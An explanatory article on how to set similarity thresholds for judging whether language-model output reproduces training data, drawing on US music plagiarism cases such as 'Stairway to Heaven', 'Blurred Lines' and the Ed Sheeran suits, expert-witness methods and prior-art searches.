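# Similarity Thresholds for Reproduced Training Data, and What Music Plagiarism Cases Teach About Them

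## What a similarity threshold has to decide

A similarity threshold is the point at which one work is close enough to another to count as a reproduction of it. Musicologists and courts have argued for decades about where to set it in disputes over whether one song copies another. Auditors of language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now face a version of the same problem.

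In one invented case, a hit song shares a phrase of eight notes with an older, obscure song, and the older song's writer sues. In another, a language model asked for a short scene produces a passage in which 40 consecutive words also appear in a published novel, and the novelist complains. In both cases it is fairly easy to compute a similarity score, a number for how alike two works or passages are under a stated rule, such as the longest run of shared words. Deciding whether a pair counts as reproduction also requires a threshold, the score above which the answer is yes.

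The trouble is that people want answers to three questions out of that one yes or no.

- Did copying take place? The songwriter may have heard the older song, or both writers may have used a run of notes that hundreds of songs contain. The 40 words may come from the novel, or from a Bible verse that the novelist quoted, or from the user, who pasted them into the request.
- How much came across? Forty words is a tiny part of a novel, but a model that outputs 40 words on one request may output the next 40 on another.
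- Does that amount matter? In US copyright law this is roughly the test of substantial similarity, which asks whether the later work took enough protected expression to infringe. Outside court it may just be whether anyone would now skip buying the book.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions for language models. Cooper made them after people planning copyright suits had asked about a paper whose figures they hoped to cite.

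### How a model comes to hold a passage

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that developers adjust by running the model over an enormous collection of text, called training data. The model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks; 50 tokens are about 37 English words. When a user supplies a prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. After "The dog barked at the", for example, a model may rate "cat" more probable than "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026). The software often picks at random, weighted by these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text on different runs.

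Most training text leaves only a general trace in a model's weights, but the model memorizes some passages, meaning that it encodes them specifically. It then gives those passages an unusually high probability. Nobody can yet locate a memorized passage in the weights, so researchers mostly look for memorization by extraction, which means getting the model to output the passage.

Lemley and Cooper describe prompting Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, a 99.2% match by simple text comparison. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The output named characters the prompt had not mentioned, but it did not follow the book's text. That failure is only weak evidence that the model contains none of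 the book, since other prompts or more attempts might have extracted some of it.

Verbatim output is identical to a training passage, word for word or token for token, while near-verbatim output differs by small insertions, deletions or substitutions. The difference matters when writing a matching rule. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, print a long passage by OpenAI's GPT-4 beside the *New York Times* article it tracks. The output drops the word "signature" before "yellow cabs", so a rule that demands exact equality breaks one long match into two shorter ones. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found starker cases, including one that an exact-match test would have missed entirely. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the chance of the exact wording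 was zero under their sampling rule, while the chance of some version within five small edits was 86%.

### Evidence of copying and the amount that matters

Deciding whether a model memorized a passage is much like deciding whether a songwriter copied a tune, because in both cases the similarity could have arisen without the source. For text, length is the main way to rule that out, since each extra word multiplies the number of ways a sentence could have gone. Cooper puts the usual minimum for an extraction claim at 50 tokens, and gives "two cups on the table" as an example of a five-word match that a good model of English could produce with no memory of any particular book. The 40 words in the opening example come to just over 50 tokens.

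A long match isn't evidence of memorization if the words were in the prompt. A chatbot given the first line of *Harry Potter* and told to repeat it will do so, but it would also repeat a sentence written this morning, which can't have been in its training data. So a 40-word match is decent evidence of memorization only after someone has checked that the words weren't in the prompt and aren't boilerplate.

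Whether the reproduced amount matters is a separate issue from whether the model memorized the text, and two court cases show that the answers can differ in either direction. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), thirteen authors sued over Meta's use of their books to train Llama. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta, partly because Llama could not generate "enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter". Neither side's expert had got more than 50 words and punctuation marks out of the model, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's note on the case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Researchers begin to accept a match as evidence of memorization at about that length, so the court could have taken memorization as proven and still found the amount trivial. The ruling concerned fair use, a defense to infringement. The court reasoned that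 output that small gave readers no direct substitute for the books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

The Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion about even shorter passages, well under 37 words. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced, sometimes with errors. The court held that a 25-word chorus and a 15-word passage of four lines were each protected by copyright in their own right, and that ChatGPT's output infringed that copyright (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Meese (2025) noted in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the judgment was not yet final.

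A memorization researcher would discard a 15-word match on its own, but the Munich court had other evidence. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data, and GEMA's prompts did little more than ask for a song's lyrics by title. OpenAI argued that users can provoke almost any output, and demonstrated this with thirteen riddles whose one-word answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA, because its prompts were nothing like the riddles. They also rejected the idea that ChatGPT had arrived at the lyrics independently, which is the old defense of a songwriter who says two people came up with the same tune.

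Some of the confusion comes from the definitions. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorized a piece of training data when you can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. "Near-exact" and "substantial" are both thresholds, and the second makes the test for copying depend partly on how much was copied. That suits their readers, who are lawyers, but an auditor who borrows the definition should know that it includes a judgment about quantity.

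### Two kinds of error

A threshold can produce false positives, which are pairs that score above it without any copying, and false negatives, which are real copies that do not score above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor has 100 pairs of a book passage and a model output, and scores each pair by its longest run of shared words. The auditor already knows that 40 of the outputs reproduce memorized text and 60 resemble the passage for some other reason.

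| Threshold (words) | Copies flagged | Copies missed | Non-copies flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 50% |
| 15 | 36 | 4 | 9 | 15% |
| 25 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 5% |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 5 words to 40 eliminates all 30 false accusations but misses half the real copies. No row is right in general. A better score, such as one that discounts stock phrases, could reduce both kinds of error at once, but changing the threshold on a given score only trades one for the other.

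The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of cases *without* copying that the threshold wrongly flags. At 15 words it is 9 out of 60, or 15%. This rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 9 out of 45, or 20%. The gap between the two grows when real copies are rarer. With 600 cases without copying instead of 60, the same 15% rate yields 90 false flags against 36 correct ones, so most flags are wrong.

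This happens with real models too. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages it had trained on, and for about 1.84% of comparable passages from after its training. So roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were text the model could have predicted without memorizing it, even though the false positive rate was under 2%.

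### Who can live with which error

Researchers who publish memorization findings would much rather miss cases than claim memorization falsely, a preference Cooper describes as the standard view. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, therefore counted a match only if it was both near-verbatim and long, and accepted that this rule would miss some genuine extraction. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, describes a similar choice in work on image generators, which counted two pictures as a match only if they were nearly identical pixel by pixel.

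A rule like that gives a lower bound on how much a model has memorized, but people keep reading it as an estimate. Carlini's team checked by hand 1,800 outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, confirmed about 600 as memorized, and stopped because that was enough to make their point. Others have since cited the 600 as if it were everything the model had memorized out of billions of training examples.

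An auditor with the opposite job, such as certifying that a hospital's model will not output patient records, can't use such a rule because they should worry mainly about misses. Cooper and colleagues' proposed test limits false positives but not false negatives, so if it doesn't flag a passage, that doesn't show the passage is safe.

Courts sit somewhere in between. In an ordinary US civil case, the claimant must show that copying is more likely than not, a standard that treats wrongly blaming a defendant and wrongly clearing one as about equally bad. A judge also rules on one pair of works, usually with other evidence, such as what the songwriter had heard or what the developer downloaded, so the decision need not rest on the similarity score alone. The burden of proof can also fall on the defendant, who has to establish fair use if they plead it.

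An output filter is software between the model and the user. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe one version, which checks each output against a database of copyrighted works before the user sees it. Such a filter doesn't need to establish memorization, because it should catch a copied page however the page was produced. Its errors are also more mundane. A false positive withholds a standard contract clause from someone who needed it, and a false negative lets a page of a novel through. But the filter runs on every answer, and nearly all answers are harmless. At a 5% false positive rate, it would block about one harmless answer in twenty, which is too many for developers to accept. Filters also complicate audits, since a model may have memorized a passage that the product never shows to users.

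### The parts of a measure

Whoever builds a measure of reproduction makes five choices, and an argument about the final number is often an argument about one of them.

Setting a similarity threshold starts with choosing what text to compare. ChatGPT gave GEMA the 25-word chorus word for word, then made up a first verse when asked for it. The percentage of matching text in the whole exchange falls as the invented verse gets longer, while the longest matching run stays at 25 words. The court treated the two answers as one, although OpenAI wanted each output judged separately.

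A threshold also needs a rule for scoring overlap. The simplest is exact matching. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the common looser method, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the source, divides by length and applies a cut-off. A similar measure in music is percent melodic identity, the share of notes that are identical after an analyst aligns two melodies.

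The measure also has to discount common material. Music experts look for prior art, meaning earlier works that contain the shared phrase, which suggest that it is common property. The same problem arises with text, since almost everything Carlini's team extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate found all over the web.

A threshold also needs a rule for repeated attempts, where the analogy with songs is weaker. A recorded song is fixed, but a model's output depends on the prompt, how the software picks tokens, and how many times someone tries. Carlini describes a court filing that compared 109 copied images with 175 million generated ones. His team had produced those 175 million by making 500 attempts at each of 350,000 training images, and he considers 350,000 the correct denominator. Using it makes the rate 500 times higher, though the evidence is the same.

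The last decision is where to set the threshold. An auditor can adopt a convention, such as 50 tokens, or run the whole procedure on matched controls, which are passages like the ones under test that were not in the training data, and set the threshold above their scores. The convention is easy to apply, but it treats all text alike, even though 50 tokens listing the American presidents in order are much easier to produce by chance than 50 tokens from the middle of a novel.

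## How courts and expert witnesses compare two songs

US law sets no number of matching notes at which copying becomes illegal, though many musicians believe it does. The copyright statute lists no musical criteria, as Laroche points out in *Striking Similarities*, an attempt to find a formula that separates infringing melodies from the rest. Judges have had to work out the standard case by case.

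Their rulings don't set a numerical threshold either. In 1923 a claimant lost even though six bars were nearly identical in both works, because the defendant's piece was 400 bars long. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed its own precedents. It had refused protection to a common four-note sequence and excused the sampling of three notes from a recording, but it had left open the possibility that seven notes could be protected. According to Laroche, the rulings differ partly because judges originally read "substantial" as a matter of quantity and later came to accept any prominent feature of a work.

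Three recent disputes show what courts do instead of counting.

| Older song | Newer song | What the claimant relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Taurus" (1967) | Led Zeppelin, "Stairway to Heaven" (1971) | Eight-measure opening passage | Jury and appeals judges sided with Led Zeppelin |
| Marvin Gaye, "Got To Give It Up" (1977) | Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, "Blurred Lines" (2013) | Many small likenesses in melody, bass and keyboard | Jury sided with Gaye's family; appeals judges let the verdict stand |
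| Marvin Gaye, "Let's Get It On" (1973) | Ed Sheeran, "Thinking Out Loud" (2014) | Four chords and their timing | Jury sided with Sheeran in one suit, judges in another |

### Proof that copying took place

A claimant who owns a valid copyright has to prove that the defendant copied from the older work and that the copying took enough protected expression to be unlawful. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so claimants usually prove it by showing both access and probative similarity.

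Access means a chance to have heard the older work. At the "Stairway" trial, the guitarist Jimmy Page denied any knowledge of "Taurus" but admitted owning the album it was on, and the jury found access. The copying need not be deliberate, and in the "Blurred Lines" trial the judge told jurors that subconscious copying was enough.

Probative similarity is similarity that copying explains better than coincidence, independent work or a shared older source. It can include material that copyright doesn't protect, such as a misprint. If two scores had the same misprint in the same bar, that would be good evidence that one transcriber had worked from the other's score. When the similarity is extreme, which lawyers call "striking", a court may infer, without separate proof, that the defendant had access to the earlier song.

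Substantial similarity concerns only protected expression, so a defendant can copy a good deal and still win if the copied material was unprotected. Judges have made this harder to follow by using the phrase "substantial similarity" at both stages. The Ninth Circuit admitted in 2020 that its own use of the phrase in both senses had caused confusion, but the Second Circuit still used it both ways in *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (2024).

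This confusion affected the inverse ratio rule. In a 1977 suit that the television producers Sid and Marty Krofft brought against McDonald's, the Ninth Circuit ruled that strong proof of access lowers the amount of similarity a claimant has to show. The judges did not explain whether this applied to proving that copying occurred or to proving that enough was taken. The rule has some merit as a test of whether copying occurred, since a modest likeness is more suspicious if the defendant had the older score. It makes no sense as a test of the amount taken, because proof of access doesn't change how much of the song was copied.

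The Ninth Circuit dropped the rule in 2020, reasoning that streaming gives almost everyone access to almost everything and that the rule favored the owners of popular works. The judges also adopted an older objection from New York, that by the rule's logic, complete access would make similarity unnecessary. Access can still be circumstantial evidence of copying. An auditor may likewise be tempted to require less similarity when a novel is known to be in the training data. Its presence there makes it more plausible that a 40-word match came from the novel, but it doesn't make 40 words a larger share of the book.

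### Who judges the amount

The Ninth Circuit uses two tests for substantial similarity, an approach that also goes back to the Krofft case. In the extrinsic test, which is objective, expert witnesses break both works into elements, set aside the unprotected ones and compare the rest. The intrinsic test is whether an ordinary, reasonable person would find the total concept and feel of the works substantially similar, and experts may not help with it. A claimant has to pass both. A judge can end a case before trial on the extrinsic test, but only a jury (or a judge sitting without one) can apply the intrinsic test. In the "Stairway" case, the jurors found no extrinsic similarity, so they never reached the intrinsic test.

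The Second Circuit, which covers New York, relies on the ordinary listener to judge similarity. In the classic formulation, from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the court asked whether the songwriter Cole Porter had taken "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he wrongfully appropriated something that belonged to the plaintiff. Musicologists may translate notation into plain English and point out objective similarities, but they may not testify that two songs are substantially similar, as the judge explained in *Griffin v. Sheeran*, a 2019 Southern District of New York ruling on the "Let's Get It On" dispute.

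If a song mixes protected and common material, New York courts ask the listener to be "more discerning" and ignore the common parts. They also tell the listener to judge the songs by their total concept and overall feel. These instructions seem hard to reconcile, since the feel of a soul ballad depends heavily on chords and drums that nobody owns.

Both circuits require a certain degree of similarity but don't define it with a number, so a new group of people sets the threshold in each case. Neither circuit requires an exact copy. Lemley and Cooper consider the near-verbatim text that researchers have extracted from language models under these two tests, and conclude that it is similar enough to infringe.

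### How a musicologist prepares two songs for comparison

A forensic musicologist is a music scholar who compares works for a legal dispute. The musicologist has to put two songs into a comparable form before their similarity can be judged, and each decision in doing so can make them seem more or less alike.

The biggest decision is which version to compare. For songs registered under the Copyright Act of 1909, which governed until 1978, both appeals courts now confine the comparison to the deposit copy, the sheet music filed with the Copyright Office. The deposit copy of "Taurus" is a single page. The one for "Got To Give It Up" is six handwritten pages that an unidentified transcriber made from the recording, because Gaye did not write sheet music or read it fluently.

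Limiting the comparison to the deposit copy can remove the strongest similarities from a case. In the Southern District of New York, Judge Louis Stanton thought that "Thinking Out Loud" might most resemble Gaye's recording of "Let's Get It On" in its bass line and drums. Neither is written on the deposit copy. He at first left open whether the recording counted, but after the "Stairway" ruling he limited the claimants to the sheet music, according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman.

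The Second Circuit defended the rule by saying that the 1909 Act required a "complete copy" and that other songwriters need to be able to look up exactly what is protected. The claimant, Structured Asset Sales, a firm that buys and securitizes royalty interests, replied that a court should compare the new song with the work itself, not with the copy on file. The problem will fade because songwriters can deposit recordings under the current statute, but lawyers are still looking for ways to use recordings in cases about older songs. At the Copyright Society's December 2025 panel, *Proving Song Infringement Through the Use of Sound Recordings*, the firm's lawyer was scheduled to argue for new registrations that add recordings to old sheet music.

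Even written music needs interpretation, because pop sheet music often gives only a melody, lyrics and chord names, and players work out the rest. John Covach, an expert for Structured Asset Sales, derived a bass line for "Let's Get It On" by taking the root of each named chord, E♭, G, A♭ and B♭. His line matched the bass in both recordings, but he conceded that it was one of many possibilities, and the trial judge excluded it. The appeals judges added that if the bass line was as obvious as Covach said, it followed automatically from the chords and could not make the combination any more original.

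The next step is to transpose both melodies, or move them into the same key. "Let's Get It On" is in E♭ major and "Thinking Out Loud" is in D major, a semitone lower. The disputed melodic hook opens with the sixth, fifth and third notes of the scale, which are C, B♭ and G in E♭ major and B, A and F♯ in D major. None of the letter names match, although a listener would hear the same three-note figure. Musicologists therefore usually number the notes by their place in the scale.

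Timing needs a similar adjustment. Lawrence Ferrara, the defense expert in the "Stairway" case, halved the note lengths of "Taurus" to line up the two openings on the page. In the Sheeran dispute, the defense treated timing as a real difference, because "Thinking Out Loud" plays its four chords in two bars and "Let's Get It On" takes four. The claimants answered that a copyist could write Gaye's song in two bars or four without changing how the chords relate.

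The musicologist also has to decide which notes to keep. Sheeran's lawyers accused the claimants' expert of deleting pitches to make the melodies look alike. The claimants admitted that the pitch sequences differed but said the shared accompaniment made up for it. In an invented example, one melody runs 6-5-3-2 in scale numbers and another runs 6-6-5-4-3-2. If the analyst compares them note by note from the start, only one of the first four notes matches, a score of 25%. If the analyst drops the repeated 6 and the passing 4 as ornaments, all four match, a score of 100%. If the analyst leaves gaps for the extra notes and counts them as misses, four of six match, a score of 67%.

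Whether two songs share chords depends on what counts as the same chord. "Blurred Lines" uses two chords, A and E. The deposit copy of "Got To Give It Up" includes A7 and E7, which are A and E with one note added to each. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, dissenting in the Ninth Circuit's *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), counted no chords in common. An analyst who ignored the added notes would have counted two. In the case over Sheeran's song, judges disagreed about the chords. Judge Stanton, following the claimants' expert, wrote that the progression was identical to Gaye's for the first 24 seconds, while the appeals judges, going by the firm's own complaint, found that the second chord differed.

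Last, the musicologist filters out unprotected elements and reports what remains. The usual exclusions are key, meter, tempo, scales, arpeggios, common chord progressions and anything else that a search of earlier songs shows to be in common use. In the "Stairway" trial, the judge told jurors that copyright does not protect descending chromatic scales, arpeggios or three-note sequences, which excluded much of what the claimant had pointed to.

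Some of these exclusions are poorly justified. Courts generally treat rhythm as common property, and the Second Circuit cited a 1952 ruling that original rhythm is rare. Laroche had already pointed to another passage in that ruling, where the judge defined rhythm as "simply the tempo in which the composition is written". But tempo is only speed, and two songs at the same speed can have entirely different rhythms.

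### Overall feel, arrangement and chords

The Gaye family's case against "Blurred Lines" relied on many similarities taken together. Their expert Judith Finell described a "constellation" of eight similarities and testified that nearly every bar of the newer song contained something similar to the older one. A second expert, Ingrid Monson, played audio that combined the vocals of each song with the accompaniment of the other. Since the Krofft case, jurors in the Ninth Circuit may find infringement from the overall effect of the similarities, even if each looks trivial by itself. The opposing expert, Sandy Wilbur, disputed every similarity on Finell's list. The jury found for the family, and after the trial judge reduced the awards, they came to about $5.3 million, plus half of future songwriting and publishing revenue.

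Judge Nguyen thought the verdict let the family copyright a musical style. She analyzed the phrase that Finell considered most distinctive, which has 10 notes in Gaye's song and 12 in "Blurred Lines". Five pitches are the same, which is 50% of the shorter phrase or 42% of the longer one. But no two notes match in pitch, rhythm and placement, so a rule that required all three would give a score of zero. She compared Finell's method to calling two pointillist paintings similar because both have some flecks of the same color. She also objected that the jury heard Monson's mash-ups but not a video the defense offered, in which a comedy group sings 38 pop songs over the same four chords.

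The two judges in the majority denied that they had protected a "groove". They said that choosing between experts was the jury's job, and that the defendants had failed to make a necessary motion before the verdict. The case is a poor guide to how much similarity is too much, because the appeals judges did not compare the songs themselves and the jurors gave only their conclusion, so nobody knows which of the eight similarities persuaded them.

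The "Stairway" case was about combinations of musical elements. Copyright can protect an original selection and arrangement of elements that nobody owns. Alexander Stewart, the expert for the "Taurus" side, listed five shared features, including the descending line, three two-note sequences and a similar "pitch collection", meaning that certain notes appear in the same proportions. Ferrara replied that the two-note matches were like the "ab" in "crab" and "absent". He said that comparing pitch collections was like calling "senator" and "treason" similar because they have the same letters. A similarity measure that ignores letter order would give those two words a score of 100%.

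The Ninth Circuit majority held that the claimant had never made an arrangement argument, because he presented five separate similarities without showing how they formed a pattern. It reasoned that if a list were enough, any two novels that shared some words would be substantially similar. Judge Sandra Ikuta, joined by one colleague, dissented on this point. She thought the combination was the claimant's central theory, and that the jury had no chance to assess it because the trial judge gave no instruction on it. Judge Paul Watford thought the instruction would have made no difference, since no reasonable jury could have found infringement. Ikuta's complaint about the jury was fair, but Ferrara's examples show why the majority was right that a list of shared parts is not enough. A claim about an arrangement has to show that the relations between the parts match.

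In its suit, Structured Asset Sales reduced the combination to two elements, the four-chord progression and the playing of its second and fourth chords slightly ahead of the beat. Judge Stanton first ruled that a jury should decide whether that pairing was original. In May 2023, a jury cleared Sheeran in the parallel suit by the co-writer's heirs. Twelve days later Stanton reversed himself, partly because two common elements were not "numerous" enough for copyright protection.

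The Second Circuit upheld the result but declined to adopt the count, noting that a simple test like the number of elements cannot settle originality. The court relied instead on Ferrara's evidence that at least two earlier songs had the same pairing, and on the danger of giving one owner a monopoly over basic musical material. Covach had called the pairing "unmistakable" but offered no evidence for this. The judges also compared the songs as wholes and found no resemblance in melody or lyrics.

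### Why a short phrase can outweigh a long one

A short passage can be better evidence of copying than a long one if there are fewer other ways it could have arisen. Judge Nguyen noted that 12 pitches allow only 1,728 different three-note sequences, while the Copyright Office registered more than 40,000 sound recordings in 2016 alone. Songwriters mostly use the seven notes of one scale, which allow only 343 three-note sequences but 823,543 seven-note sequences. These counts wrongly treat every note as a free choice. Once a melody has started down a scale, the next few notes are easy to guess, so a 12-note run down the scale may be weaker evidence of copying than five notes with an odd leap in the middle.

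A short match can also count because the copied passage is important to listeners. A hook may last three seconds and be the only part anyone remembers. In the Ninth Circuit, a copied portion that is small relative to the whole work can still support a finding of substantial similarity if it is qualitatively important. The three sampled notes failed on both length and importance, since they filled about six seconds of a four-and-a-half-minute piece and the judges saw nothing significant about them. A measure based only on length gives a dozen notes of a scale more weight than a five-note hook.

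### Why the experts disagree

Each side in these cases hires its own musicologist. A lawyer who receives an unhelpful opinion can look for another expert, so the court hears from two people whom the parties chose for their conclusions. This selection alone would produce disagreement even if every witness were sincere. Stewart and Ferrara faced each other in both the "Stairway" and the Sheeran disputes, each time on the same sides.

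Experts using this method can also easily disagree in good faith. Judge Nguyen observed that nobody disputed that the snippets Finell had found in "Blurred Lines" existed, only whether they mattered. In the Southern District of New York, both sides accepted that at least thirteen songs had used Gaye's chord progression before he did, but the experts disagreed on whether it was commonplace.

Jurors and judges are poorly equipped to tell whether a similarity between two songs comes from copying. Laroche worries that a juror might take it for copying when two songs both end on a sustained home chord, though a great many songs do. Even Learned Hand, one of the most respected American judges, admitted to deciding a music case by "such musical sense as I have".

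### Fixing the choices before scoring

An auditor comparing a model's output with a book makes the same decisions as the musicologist, and should make them before seeing any similarity scores. They choose an edition of the book, and decide whether the output is each answer or the whole conversation, and whether to take it before or after any filter. They then decide which differences to ignore, such as capitals, punctuation, line breaks and spelling. This is called normalization, and it is the text equivalent of transposing into one key. If a model reproduces the American edition of a novel and the auditor has the British one, one spelling difference can split a match in two, as the missing word "signature" did in GPT-4's copy of the *New York Times* article. The auditor also leaves out the usual material, such as prompt words and boilerplate.

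The order matters because two versions, three normalizations and two sets of exclusions give 12 possible scores for one passage. If each score had a 5% false positive rate and they were independent, an auditor who reported the highest would wrongly flag 46% of passages that involved no copying. The scores would be strongly correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. An auditor can avoid this problem by settling on one combination and applying it unchanged to matched controls. An expert witness can't easily do that, because the two songs are already in dispute when the lawyer calls.

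A rule chosen early may look sensible on prose but mangle poetry or computer code. Auditors can address this by testing the rules on passages outside the audit and, if a rule has to change later, publishing the scores under both versions.

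## Searching earlier works to see whether shared material is common

Experts in music plagiarism cases search for prior art, such as the thirteen or more songs that used Marvin Gaye's chord progression before he did. Patent law requires an invention to be new, but copyright law only forbids copying, so in theory an earlier similar song matters only if the defendant might have drawn on it. Fishman and Garcia (2023), in *Authoring Prior Art*, interviewed several of the most active music experts and analyzed dozens of their reports. They found that in practice the experts regard this research as a major part of their job, and that judges increasingly hold it against a party who leaves it out.

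Many of these experts also use prior art to decide what anyone should be allowed to own. An auditor of a language model mostly needs it to work out whether a similarity could have arisen without copying.

### Running a search

The lawsuit over Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" (2013) is a well-documented example. Marcus Gray, a rapper who records as Flame, and two co-claimants said the song copied its ostinato, a short, repeated instrumental phrase, from their "Joyful Noise" (2008). In 2019 a jury awarded them about $2.8 million.

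The searcher starts by isolating what the two songs share. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Gray v. Hudson* (2022), the "Dark Horse" figure runs 3-3-3-3-2-2-1-5 in scale numbers, while "Joyful Noise" alternates between 3-3-3-3-2-2-2-1 and 3-3-3-3-2-2-2-6. Both use notes of equal length. The last two notes differ, so the shared figure is 3-3-3-3-2-2. A search for all eight notes from either song would include notes the songs don't share.

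Next, the searcher decides what counts as an occurrence. Lawrence Ferrara, again the defense expert, offered "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas", which has the same six scale numbers but in a major key, while both disputed songs are in minor. He also offered "Merrily We Roll Along", which has only five notes, 3-3-3-2-2, with the third held twice as long. The judges accepted both tunes as evidence that the pitch sequence was ordinary, though a stricter searcher could have rejected them.

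A searcher can look up a tune by its notes in a printed melody dictionary or, faster, in a database. Fifteen musicologists who took no part in the trial searched two databases for CCCCBB, which is the figure in A minor, and reported the results in their *Brief of Amicus Curiae Musicologists in Support of Defendants' Renewed Motion* (2020). Themefinder, a collection of classical, Renaissance and folk openings, returned 6 matches in the same key and 26 in any key. RISM, an international catalog of historical music sources, returned more than 2,000.

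That search string contains pitches but no rhythm, which makes matches easier to find. But the step from 3 to 2 is one semitone in a minor scale and two in a major one, so a search for the exact minor-key intervals would miss "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas", which is in a major key. It would also pick up tunes in which the same semitone drop falls elsewhere in the scale.

Neither database covers modern pop, so the searcher should also check the defendant's genre. Ferrara named three more recent pieces that move from 3 to 2 to 1 in an even rhythm, including "Love Me or Hate Me" by Dr. Luke, a co-defendant. An earlier song by the accused writer is especially useful because it suggests a source for the figure other than the claimant.

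Finally, the searcher reports the hits with their dates. Wilson (2024), in *The Case for Common Property in Musical Objects*, prints some of the melodies, including a minuet from Rameau's opera *Platée* of 1745. A tune that old can't derive from either song. A tune from 2010 would be harder to interpret, because Perry's team could have taken the figure from it, but its writer could have taken the figure from Gray.

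RISM catalogs manuscripts and printed editions, so several copies of a popular piece can each add a hit. The 2,000 matches that Wilson treats as separate compositions may therefore include the same piece more than once.

The trial judge threw out the verdict in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2022. The appeals opinion doesn't support Wilson's claim that the musicologists' search convinced both courts. The trial judge had cited the databases once, after a long list of trial evidence, and neither the defendants nor the musicologists raised them on appeal. The judges relied more on Ferrara's unrefuted testimony about earlier songs and on concessions by Gray's own expert, Todd Decker, who had testified that no composer was entitled to monopolize the rhythm and that no single similarity would have been enough for him.

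### What a hit is worth, and what an empty search is worth

Finding the shared material in an earlier work weakens the case for copying because it makes an innocent explanation more likely. Dividing the probability of the likeness if the defendant copied by its probability if the defendant didn't gives a measure of how strongly the likeness supports copying. A copyist who wants a musical figure reproduces it, so the first probability can be taken as 1. If one song in 600 has the figure anyway, the likeness is 600 times more probable with copying than without. If one song in ten has it, the ratio is only 10, and a modest amount of other evidence could outweigh it.

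The 1 in 600 rate for the Perry figure is real but rough. RISM (2020) reported about 2,300 hits among its 1.4 million incipits, the encoded opening notes or bars of pieces. Those pieces are mostly 18th- and 19th-century European music, though, and a pop hook can come anywhere in a song. If a song had 50 phrases, each as likely to contain the figure as those openings, there would be about an 8% chance that the figure appeared in the song.

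Musicologize's *Music Expert Witness Services*, a forensic musicologist's account of the job, notes that nobody can search all of music and that failing to find a match doesn't prove originality. Suppose a searcher checks 1,000 randomly chosen soul songs and doesn't find a particular musical figure. By a standard statistical rule, the figure probably appears in fewer than 3 in 1,000 soul songs. In a genre of 100,000 songs, up to 300 could still contain it.

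Searching a bigger collection helps only if people wrote the music in it. All the Music, a project that generates melodies by computer and gives them away, has produced over 200 billion files. Finding a disputed tune there is not evidence of how common it is, because the program did not favor tunes that songwriters like.

Ronald Selle lost *Selle v. Gibb* (1984) in the Seventh Circuit largely because his expert had not searched earlier works for the material the two songs shared. Selle had sued the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love", which he thought copied his song "Let It End". He had played his song two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven companies, of which eight returned it and three never replied. With almost no evidence that the Bee Gees had access to the song, he had to rely on striking similarity.

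Selle's expert, the music professor Arrand Parsons, found that 24 notes in the first eight bars of the two songs matched in pitch and position. That is 71% of the 34 notes in those bars of Selle's song and 60% of the 40 in the Bee Gees'. In the last four bars, 14 notes in each song were identical in pitch. Parsons testified that the songs could not have been written independently. The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge overrode the verdict and the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision.

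A plaintiff who relies on striking similarity must rule out coincidence, independent creation and a prior common source. The judges found that Parsons had addressed only independent creation. If Selle and the Bee Gees had each borrowed from the same older tune, their notes would match even though neither had heard the other's song. Selle's lawyer argued that the defendants had to prove a common source, but the judges disagreed.

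The evidence even included a starting point for a search, a tape on which the defense had mixed segments of the two songs with pieces such as Beethoven's Fifth, the Beatles' "From Me to You" and two earlier songs by Barry Gibb. The judges heard at least superficial similarities, yet Selle's side, which had put the tape into evidence, never asked Parsons about it. The tape was not a proper search, since a few similar pieces chosen by one party are weak evidence of how common a melody is. But the burden was on Selle, and his expert had not addressed at all whether the shared material was common.

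### When a run of common parts is distinctive

If prior art for each part of a melody were enough to clear a defendant, almost no defendant would lose. Frieler and Müllensiefen (2020), in *Neue Entwicklungen in der forensischen Musikpsychologie*, report a study in which the melodies in a pop collection consisted entirely of short snippets that appear in many other songs, especially when rhythm was ignored. A long run of ordinary snippets in the same order can therefore be good evidence of copying, much as a sentence of ordinary words can be.

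The Ninth Circuit accepted that even an eight-note figure could be protected as an arrangement of common elements. It did not think Gray's qualified, because the overlap was six notes that changed pitch once, between neighboring notes of a scale, which left little order to copy.

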